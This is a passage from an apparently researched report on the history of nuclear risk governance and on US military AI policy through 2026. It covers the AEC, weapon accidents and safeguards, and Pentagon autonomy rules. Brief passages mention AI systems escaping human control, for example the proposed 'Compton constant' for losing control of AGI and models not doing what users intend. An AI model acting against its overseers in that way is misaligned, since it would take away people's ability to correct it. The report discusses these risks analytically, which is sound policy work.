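A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was about 130 kilometres east of Bikini, outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

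The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, first announced that some people had unexpectedly been exposed to radiation but had no burns and were well. Many islanders developed burns soon afterwards. At the end of March the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the boat must have been well inside the danger zone. The United States later paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. It greatly enlarged the zone and tightened the weather rules, but it fired Romeo only 26 days after Bravo. The accident also revealed three earlier hydrogen explosions to the public, according to *Experiment in Annihilation*, a critical account of the test.

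### The agency that promoted and regulated

Strauss had to reassure the public about fallout while running the programme that produced it. Admitting that the danger was serious would have given opponents a reason to stop the tests. This conflict could affect his judgement even if he never lied, because doubtful evidence can seem reassuring to someone who needs the next test to go ahead.

A law passed later in 1954 extended this conflict of interest to civilian power. It required the AEC both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to decide whether those reactors were safe. Strict rules would raise costs and slow the industry the agency was trying to create.

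By the early 1970s the arrangement had lost much of its credibility. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the AEC had largely evaded its new duty to weigh environmental damage. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the agency's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would prevent a reactor from melting, and that managers had discouraged them from saying so. The 1973 oil crisis added another reason for change, since the Nixon administration wanted an agency devoted to energy research. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

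The reform left the bomb makers largely responsible for regulating their own safety practices. The new regulator licensed power stations but had no authority over nuclear tests or warheads. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine safety at weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations.

### When the model may be wrong

Teller's group had an easier task in the ignition calculation than Bravo's designers had in their forecast. The group needed only to show that one quantity always exceeded another, and they could choose assumptions so that every known error overstated the danger. Bravo's designers needed a best estimate, which could be too high or too low. A danger zone based on a best estimate will be too small whenever the true figure is higher.

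Worst-case assumptions protect against errors in the numbers, but they do not help if something is missing from the model. That was the gap the three physicists acknowledged when they mentioned a more complicated kind of burning. The risk analysts Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later gave the problem a general form. If a safety argument has a probability *a* of being sound, the chance of disaster is

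*P* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

where *p* is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound and *q* the chance if it is flawed. Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that a flawed one leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake, and further decimal places in *p* would make no difference.

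This arithmetic does not mean that the air was in danger, because *q* was also small in the ignition case. Most mistakes in the report would still have left the atmosphere far too cool to burn. Weapons designers also soon found that even deuterium, a much better fuel than air, was hard to ignite on purpose. Such separate evidence is worth more than a recheck of the first argument because it depends on different facts. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be around to record the opposite result.

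Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One hypothetical danger was a particle that would convert the planet into a different kind of matter. A group of physicists set upper limits on the risk using the fact that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The first version of their paper described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that wording after Kent objected, and said they regarded their theoretical arguments as sufficient.

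Kent stresses that an upper limit on a risk differs from an estimate of it, and the true risk may well have been zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone must be willing to accept a risk that large. Kent therefore wants society to agree on how much risk is acceptable before an experiment is ready, and to include experts with no stake in whether it goes ahead.

### Early foresight, little sacrifice

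Teller and his colleagues identified the risk that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere three years before they had one, a clear case of foresight in a state programme. Foresight about fallout did less to protect people. Officials knew of the danger before 1954 and had earlier evacuated the people it threatened, but they did not evacuate them for their most powerful test.

The ignition work took some theorists' time and, later, time on an accelerator at Oak Ridge. No known evidence shows that it delayed Trinity. Because the answer was reassuring, we cannot tell from this episode whether the government would have abandoned the bomb if the answer had been frightening. Compton supposedly would have, but Oppenheimer, Groves and the president would also have had a say. The larger danger zone and stricter weather rules of 1954 did constrain testing, but they were adopted only after people had been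 hurt.

No independent reviewer could stop either test. The 1974 reform created an outside regulator for civilian reactors but gave it little authority over weapons. Weapons development, the nuclear work most like a secret AI project, therefore remained under the weakest external control.

AI researchers have used the ignition story mainly as an example and a source of terminology. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues proposed that researchers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AGI ends with people losing control. The proposal came from academics, and no government is known to require such an estimate. The estimate would also be much harder to defend than the result in LA-602. Teller's group could set upper limits on how readily nitrogen fuses and how much heat a bomb produces, but AI developers have no accepted theory that sets comparable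 limits on what a new model might do.

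## Accidents with nuclear weapons and the devices that prevent them

A nuclear weapon stays dangerous for decades while crews store it, repair it and fly it over populated areas. It must explode whenever the president orders it to, and never at any other time. Weapons engineers call these requirements "always" and "never". They conflict because every switch that must close before a bomb can explode is another part that may fail when the order comes. If a bomb has two switches that each close correctly 99 times in 100, it will work only about 98 times in 100.

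The first American bombs met the "never" requirement because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. A crash before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military began introducing "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core already in place. These suited the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force, which wanted some of its aircraft armed and ready at all times.

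The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes documents showing that officials had warnings before the worst accidents. In 1958 Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman who had played down the fallout from Bravo, warned that a crash could set off the explosives in a sealed-pit weapon and scatter plutonium, which might force an evacuation. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and in August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero".

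Specialists at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most non-nuclear parts of American warheads, were less confident. In a survey of February 1959, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, they wrote that the demand for readiness made safety a matter of "playing percentages". Carlson had to collect accident records from armed services that were reluctant to share them. He feared that other countries might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

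### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

For much of the 1960s, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of them leaked fuel from a wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of almost 4 megatons.

As the aircraft came apart, it pulled safety pins from the bombs, much as a crew would when dropping them. The first bomb's generator supplied power, its parachute opened, and it completed most of the steps towards an explosion. It stopped only because a crew-controlled switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. When it hit the ground, the shock turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts.

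Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, reviewed the case in 1969. He counted four safety mechanisms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One did not work in the air, the break-up defeated two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. Wellerstein's *The Final Switch* (2013) notes that Jones was correcting a popular account that had overstated the bomb's yield, so he was probably not trying to make the story more frightening. The switch worked as designed, but switches of that type had failed in other incidents, and the first bomb had no other working safeguard.

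On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker while refuelling above Palomares, a village in southern Spain, and seven airmen died. One of the B-52's four bombs landed nearly intact, and another sank in the Mediterranean, where the US Navy took almost three months to recover it. The conventional explosives in the other two went off and spread plutonium over the village and its fields. The National Security Archive counts three such explosions, but that does not fit what happened to the bomb that landed nearly intact and the one that sank.

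Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire forced the crew to abandon another B-52 near Thule air base in Greenland, and one of them died. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Workers spent months removing contaminated snow and ice. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that the Pentagon then stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert, seven years after Goldsboro.

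Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, so the most important safeguards held. But nothing on the bombs prevented the contamination that Strauss had predicted.

### One chance in a million

One-point safety was the main protection at Palomares and Thule. In these bombs, a shell of explosive around the core must go off at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point, and the lopsided blast should break up the core before a chain reaction can grow. Designers began testing this with real explosives in 1955, and at least one test produced a small nuclear yield.

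In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the AEC, set numerical limits. They appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell:

- If the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The bomb's basic design must achieve this without a separate safety device.
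- In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty parts cause a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In a fire, crash or other abnormal event, the limit is one in a million for each warhead exposed.

Walske sent the second and third limits to the AEC less than eight weeks after Thule. But *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) dates the work on numerical requirements to 1967 and 1968, so it probably began as a response to Palomares.

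Officials had no agreed way to set limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons safety, describes a 1955 Army study based on the premise that the country could tolerate such explosions as often as it suffered equally destructive earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. This put the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident on American soil at one in 100,000 a year. But a nuclear accident, unlike a natural disaster, could be mistaken for a Soviet attack, and the government had chosen to create the risk.

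Walske's limits were much stricter for each weapon, but the Drell panel found "nothing magic" about them and said there was no clear answer to how safe is safe enough. The US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s. If every warhead had met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance that a fault would ever set off any of them in normal handling would have been about 3 in 100,000. The total risk from accidents is harder to calculate because it also depends on how many accidents happen.

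Experience cannot confirm such small probabilities. The explosives in six bombs went off at Palomares and Thule without a nuclear yield, but even if each bomb had had a 10 percent chance of producing one, there would have been about an even chance that none would. Designers therefore rely heavily on calculation. In the late 1980s faster computers allowed them to model explosions in three dimensions, and they found that earlier two-dimensional models had underestimated the danger for some warheads.

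### Strong links, weak links and safer explosives

At Goldsboro, a crash had imitated many of the signals of a real attack. In 1972, Sandia developed a solution that isolates the parts that fire the bomb behind a barrier against stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes after an operator sends a specific coded signal, which a loose wire is very unlikely to reproduce. The other closes only when it senses the motion of a real flight to a target.

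Fire could eventually destroy the barrier or the strong links, so the designers added a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the bomb can't explode without and that fails at a lower temperature. The weak link should disable the bomb before the heat destroys the other protections.

According to the Drell panel, analysis and tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Two independent links therefore meet the limit, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. But if one accident in 10,000 defeated both links at once, for example by crushing them, the total risk would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The weak link reduces this danger but cannot rule out a shared failure that nobody has thought of.

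Insensitive high explosive addresses the contamination problem. The panel's figures suggest that ordinary explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, whereas the insensitive kind needs more than 1,200. But the insensitive kind contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it, which makes the warhead heavier. Sandia also studied a "super-safe" bomb from 1968 to 1970 under the name Project Crescent, which Stevens lists among Sandia's advanced projects. No such bomb entered service.

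### Coded locks

None of these devices would stop a soldier who had a working weapon and knew how to use it. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with very few American guards. Sandia was already developing an electromechanical lock, later called a permissive action link, which keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks helped enforce the rule that only the president can order a nuclear launch. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this concentration of power with AI executives' control over releasing models.

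Commanders worried that the codes might not reach them in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. In 1990, submarine crews needed an outside order to launch a missile, but they were physically able to launch one without an outside code.

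### Warnings and delays

The table compares the date of the first clear warning of each hazard with the date of the response. Deciding which warning came first is partly a matter of judgement, and specialists probably had some of these concerns earlier.

| Measure | Early warning | Response | Position in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending armed airborne alert | Strauss, 1958; Goldsboro, 1961 | 1968 | No armed patrols |
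| Strong and weak links | Carlson's survey, 1959; Goldsboro, 1961 | First weapon in 1977 | In 52% of weapons |
| Insensitive explosive | Strauss, 1958; Palomares, 1966 | First weapon in 1979 | In 25% of weapons |
| Coded locks | Congressional tour, 1960 | Order for Europe in 1962 | No outside code needed on Trident submarines |
| Taking the SRAM-A missile off alert | Sandia, 1974 | June 1990 | Removed from alert bombers |

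Some of the delay was unavoidable, because engineers had to invent and test the devices. But much of it came after they had working designs. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, wrote in 1959 that safety had to be balanced with reliability and "quick reaction time". He also objected to some safety controls, including the cords that pulled out the bombs' safety pins. Those cords helped start the arming sequence at Goldsboro, so at least that objection was justified, though he had made it for operational reasons. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a follow-up to the 1959 survey, likewise sought a "satisfactory balance" between peacetime safety and military use.

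In the mid-1970s Sandia found that it could not say how likely some weapons were to explode in an accident. Because no weapon had ever exploded accidentally, senior officials decided they could study the problem further and make improvements gradually. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. A presidential task group called this delay "distressing". Schlosser largely credits Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, for the continued pressure, and says the Pentagon preferred to spend money on new weapons. The Drell panel reached a similar conclusion about the Pentagon's priorities.

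The SRAM-A was a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers. From 1974, specialists repeatedly warned that a fire on a parked bomber could spread the missile's plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. In September 1980, a B-52 with nuclear weapons aboard caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours while a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The missiles stayed on alert until June 1990, when the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took them off alert after the concerns had become public.

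The Navy's Trident II missile shows most exactly how much performance the military refused to give up for safety. In 1983 officials chose ordinary explosive for its W88 warhead, which still uses it, because they wanted each missile to carry eight warheads as far as possible. Insensitive explosive would have meant a modestly smaller yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. Officials also chose a more dangerous propellant, although the safer one would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

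The Navy defended this choice by pointing out that it loaded the missiles at isolated bases and kept them at sea much of the time, so an accident would threaten fewer people than one at an airfield. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a critique by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, adds that by 1995 the government had resolved most of the Drell panel's concerns, largely by retiring older weapons. The group also calculated that safety upgrades bought far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. This is a fair objection to expensive upgrades, but the low estimates of risk depended on models, some of which the panel had found misleading, and on a short history without an accidental nuclear explosion.

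### Can good organisations prevent such accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody has foreseen, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. In his view, an extra safeguard can add to the danger, because it makes the system harder to understand and may encourage people to take more risks.

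Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, where people did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. According to their theory of high-reliability organisations, such accidents are rare because leaders put safety first, systems have backups, and staff train constantly, report mistakes and can act on their own when something goes wrong.

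Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory, since there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found many near misses, and organisations often protected their reputations instead of learning from these incidents. He also gave more weight than Perrow had to conflicts of interest, since commanders wanted readiness as well as safety.

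The Goldsboro accident supports Perrow and Sagan on one important point. The bomb had several safeguards, but a single event defeated more than one of them, so counting them made the bomb seem safer than it was. Thule is an even better example, because there the backup for a warning system created a new way for that system to give a false alarm. The bomber was watching a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. If the bomber had crashed into the station and its weapons had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once and might have concluded that war had begun.

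The optimists can point out that the Pentagon afterwards ended the flights, and that Sandia designed a bomb in which a crash was much less likely to reproduce the conditions of an attack. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) attributes Sandia's approach to lessons from accidents, incidents and tests. La Porte also objected that his group had described how some organisations achieved unusually good records and had never claimed that any could avoid every accident.

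Perrow and Sagan explain better than high-reliability theory why these accidents happened and why reform took so long. High-reliability theory is more useful for explaining how specialists at Sandia improved the weapons, though it fits the laboratory better than the whole military system.

### Sharing safety with rivals

An accidental Soviet explosion could also have started a war, so the United States had reason to want safer Soviet weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described American safeguards, including coded locks, partly for a Soviet audience. American scientists also discussed the idea with Soviet colleagues. In 1971 the two governments agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards and to notify each other of an accident that might create a risk of nuclear war.

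Cooperation went further after the Cold War. The United States gave Russia protective blankets for warheads, secure containers and equipment for railway wagons, and specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on security. But in the 1990s the United States refused to give China the technology for coded locks. After the September 2001 attacks, it spent close to $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, much of it on training and physical security, but again withheld the American locks.

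In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this pattern depends on the complexity of the technology as well as political will. A country can share the basic idea of a lock in a speech, but advanced locks are built deep into a warhead. Helping another country install them requires long cooperation between experts who trust one another, and may reveal how the weapons work. American and Russian scientists had built such relationships by the 1990s, but the United States had much weaker ones with China and Pakistan.

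Ding's explanation fits these cases well, although it is hard to separate from political and legal explanations. American officials worried that the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred some assistance to Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs. Safety assistance can also make a rival more willing to deploy its weapons. The same distinction could apply to AI developers, who can publish the idea behind a safety test but may have to expose a model's inner workings to help a rival apply it.

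### A second agency without a veto

American specialists identified both main hazards before Goldsboro, and the government eventually spent heavily to reduce them, but it usually refused to give up much military capability. The largest operational sacrifice was ending airborne alert, which the Pentagon did only after several crashes and once it had missiles that could survive a surprise attack.

The nuclear weapons programme had one advantage over Detrick and the Soviet germ programme: the civilian agency that designed the warheads shared responsibility for their safety. Experts in its laboratories could challenge the military and often did, but they could not take a weapon out of service.

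The Drell panel found that the armed service using a weapon chaired the two main groups that reviewed it, and that most of the groups' members usually reported to that service. An officer who raised an awkward problem might therefore harm his career. The panel wanted separate teams to look for flaws and take disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof. The two departments that built and used the weapons would still make the final decision under this proposal.

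At least one safety method developed for nuclear weapons has spread to other technologies. In the early 1960s Bell Laboratories developed fault-tree analysis for the Minuteman missile's launch system. Engineers start with a disaster, such as an unauthorised launch, and work backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. Boeing, which also worked on Minuteman, adopted the method for airliners, and a government study applied it to nuclear reactors in 1975. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers are now weakening the risk standards that grew out of this nuclear-era work.

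## American military and intelligence rules for AI

American national-security bodies have applied some of their older caution to AI. The Pentagon had rules for autonomous weapons ten years before ChatGPT appeared, and in 2024 the government's nuclear weapons specialists began testing AI models for dangerous knowledge. Since January 2026, however, the administration has withdrawn part of this system and told officials to treat many of the remaining checks as obstacles.

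### Approval for autonomous weapons

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had mistaken both aircraft for missiles, and the crews had very little time to question the identification. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive's purpose was to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead a weapon to attack something by mistake.

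The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves a lot to interpretation. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions.

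The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a senior review that comes on top of the ordinary weapons review and has two stages:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve the system.
2. Before troops receive it, the first two officials must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

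The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The directive also exempts some defences that people supervise, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or base. Patriot does a similar job, so systems like it, which have had the best-known failures, may never need the review.

After engineers change a system, they must retest it to make sure its safety features still work. This rule matters especially for AI because a new version of a model can behave differently in ways its makers did not plan.

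It is unclear whether the senior review has ever stopped or delayed a weapon. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense cited an earlier official statement that no system had yet needed the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or officials had granted waivers. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous.

### The 2024 memorandum

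In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. A framework issued with it barred military and intelligence agencies from certain uses of AI. They could not use it to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not rely on it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. They also had to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Other sensitive uses required extra precautions, such as a written risk assessment, but officials could waive them.

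The memorandum also assigned AI testing to the agencies that knew most about older weapons. It told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, to build a system for quickly testing whether AI models could increase nuclear risks. It told several agencies to plan similar classified tests for risks from chemical and biological weapons.

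An AI company can't do the nuclear part of this well by itself. Much of the physics of bomb design is secret by law, so the company's staff can't tell whether a model's answer is a real step towards a weapon or plausible nonsense. If a government expert tells them the answer is right, the expert has revealed a secret. The NNSA and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had worked together on testing since April 2024 and found a partial solution. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that revealed nothing classified, and Anthropic used it to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic said the filter had been right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests on invented conversations.

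Biology is different because most of the relevant knowledge is public, and the hard part is the laboratory work. In 2024 OpenAI and the Los Alamos laboratory announced a study of whether an AI model could help people perform ordinary tasks such as growing cells. A model that makes a novice much better at harmless work may do the same for dangerous work.

These projects are among the best evidence in any of the cases that specialists can apply their knowledge to a new technology, since they involve the same agency and sometimes the same experts. But they deal with what the public might do with a company's model and do not govern the Pentagon's own use of AI.

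### What was still in force in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", including the list of prohibited uses.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 edition apparently still in force; an update was due by 3 September |
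| 2024 memorandum and its prohibited uses | Rescinded |
| 2024 orders for classified nuclear, chemical and biological tests | Rescinded, though agencies may continue testing on other authority |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Congress stated this as policy in a defence law of December 2024 |
| January 2026 AI strategy | In force |
| June 2026 memorandum | In force, with a classified annex due by 3 September |

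The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear or biological weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had separately told the Commerce Department's AI centre to examine advanced models for nuclear and biological risks with help from other agencies, so the testing probably did not end in June. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because much of the work is classified.

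The new memorandum replaced the detailed list of prohibitions with a shorter one. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

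Under the memorandum's safety requirements, AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each term. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Officials had until 3 October to propose standard methods for testing AI in national-security systems. However, the memorandum sets no maximum failure rate, and it directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay".

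It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 and an annual review. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the policy on a fixed schedule for the first time. Annual revision could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives each set of officials a regular chance to relax them. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops and civilians under a rapid revision. According to his office, he was worried that officials would shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive, but Congress does not have to approve the change.

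### The January 2026 strategy

The push for speed had begun five months earlier. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent his senior staff a six-page AI strategy, issued by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. He wanted an "AI-first" military and set up seven projects to lead the effort. One would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading companies' models. Another would develop AI agents to help with battle planning, up to and including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

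Hegseth wrote that new models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The "blockers" he said officials must eliminate included rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring, but also "test and evaluation and certification" and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks.

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly to deal with these blockers. It can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one imposed by the department or another part of the executive branch rather than by Congress. It cannot waive the law of war or the operational tests required by statute before a major weapons programme enters full production. But Congress has written few laws about testing AI models. Most of the detailed rules are in the Pentagon's own directives, instructions and manuals, so the board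 may have more power over AI than over aircraft or ships.

Directive 3000.09 is also non-statutory. Hegseth did not mention it in the strategy, and it already has its own waiver procedure, under which the deputy secretary decides. It is unclear whether the board could bypass that procedure. There is no known public list of the requirements the board has waived.

Hegseth also ordered that every contract for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. A supplier that signs such a contract lets the Pentagon use its model for anything the law allows, even if the company's usual terms forbid it. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicts tension between this language and the safety limits that companies commonly build into their products. The clause matters because the law leaves a lot open. For instance, no American statute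 bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them.

### Imperfect alignment

In the strategy's most disputed sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," but he did not define alignment.

An AI researcher would probably read the sentence to mean that the military should use models even if they do not reliably do what their users intend. But in large organisations "imperfect alignment" can also mean that some departments have not yet agreed on a plan, and the context partly supports this reading. The passage is about how quickly offices adopt AI, and elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another.

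The office politics reading is at least as likely as the technical one, so the sentence is poor evidence that Hegseth knowingly accepted the danger of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. But someone in a programme office could reasonably read it either way, and Hegseth did nothing to rule out the more dangerous reading. He ordered officials to measure how fast they deployed AI, how much people used it and whether models were "objective", but not to count failures or test whether models follow instructions. The definition of steerability in Trump's June memorandum partly fills that gap.

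### Delay as a military risk

The Pentagon argues for speed on the grounds that waiting can also kill people. In a speech three days after the strategy was released, Hegseth said the department would now treat barriers such as testing and contracting rules as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). If an enemy has better software, soldiers may die because their own was still awaiting approval. Officials may be blamed for approving a faulty system but are rarely blamed for delaying a good one, so the offices that approve equipment may be too cautious.

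The argument is strongest for defences against drones. In September 2026 Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may no longer repeat each other's safety reviews of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed. Officials can give temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The memo doesn't change the existing rules on using the equipment. This approach is sensible when troops face a known threat and have test results for the equipment.

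The same reasoning is harder to apply to general AI models. Nobody can predict everything that three million people will ask a model to do, so the risk of using it is much more uncertain than the risk from a particular drone defence. A flaw in one widely used model could also appear in many offices and units at once, so a delay might reveal a failure before it affects the whole force.

Hegseth went further at the end of September, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the military will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat". Combat reveals problems that a test range misses, and Hegseth cited Ukraine as an example of rapid adaptation, but a failure during a weapon's first combat trial can harm the people nearby.

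Critics who specialise in government contracts object more to how the January strategy achieves speed than to speed itself. They argue that the strategy turns oversight from a minimum requirement for every project into something project managers can negotiate. "Any lawful use" language also shifts the work of managing risks from the company to the government, while retirements, buyouts and job cuts are reducing the contracting staff who would have to do that work.

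Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 memorandum already allowed waivers. The Pentagon now also has a board whose job is to remove requirements, and it has weakened the offices that might defend them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. Congress created that office in 1983 to give independent judgements on new weapons. The office for responsible AI was also short of staff in early 2026. The critics' point about staffing is therefore stronger than their point about waivers, because even a well-designed waiver process needs staff with the time and knowledge to refuse requests.

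### Are AI systems excused from older safety standards?

Khlaaf and West make a broader complaint. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose a person to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. He thought experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept.

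According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over that second job. These organisations cite a race with China and speculative dangers to humanity as reasons to adopt AI quickly in defence. They also use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in weaker senses than safety engineers do. Khlaaf and West think a military AI system should meet the same thresholds as any other equipment whose failure could kill.

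A Pentagon standard called MIL-STD-882 sets one of the main thresholds. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is, and a more senior official must accept the larger risks. In the 2012 edition, an accident counts as "improbable" if its chance over the life of an item is below one in a million. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that an AI model made a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in a million, engineers would need about three million realistic trials without a single such mistake. They would have to run and check 100,000 trials a day to finish within Hegseth's 30 days, and repeat the tests for the next model.

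However, the standard does not require a failure probability for ordinary software either, because nobody can reliably calculate one for a single software function. It instead calls for more thorough work, including analysis of the design and code, as software gains more control over a more serious hazard. That alternative also fails for large AI models, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which engineers cannot inspect line by line as they would a program. Khlaaf and West are right that such a model would struggle to pass, but the difficulty would exist even if nobody had tried to weaken the standard.

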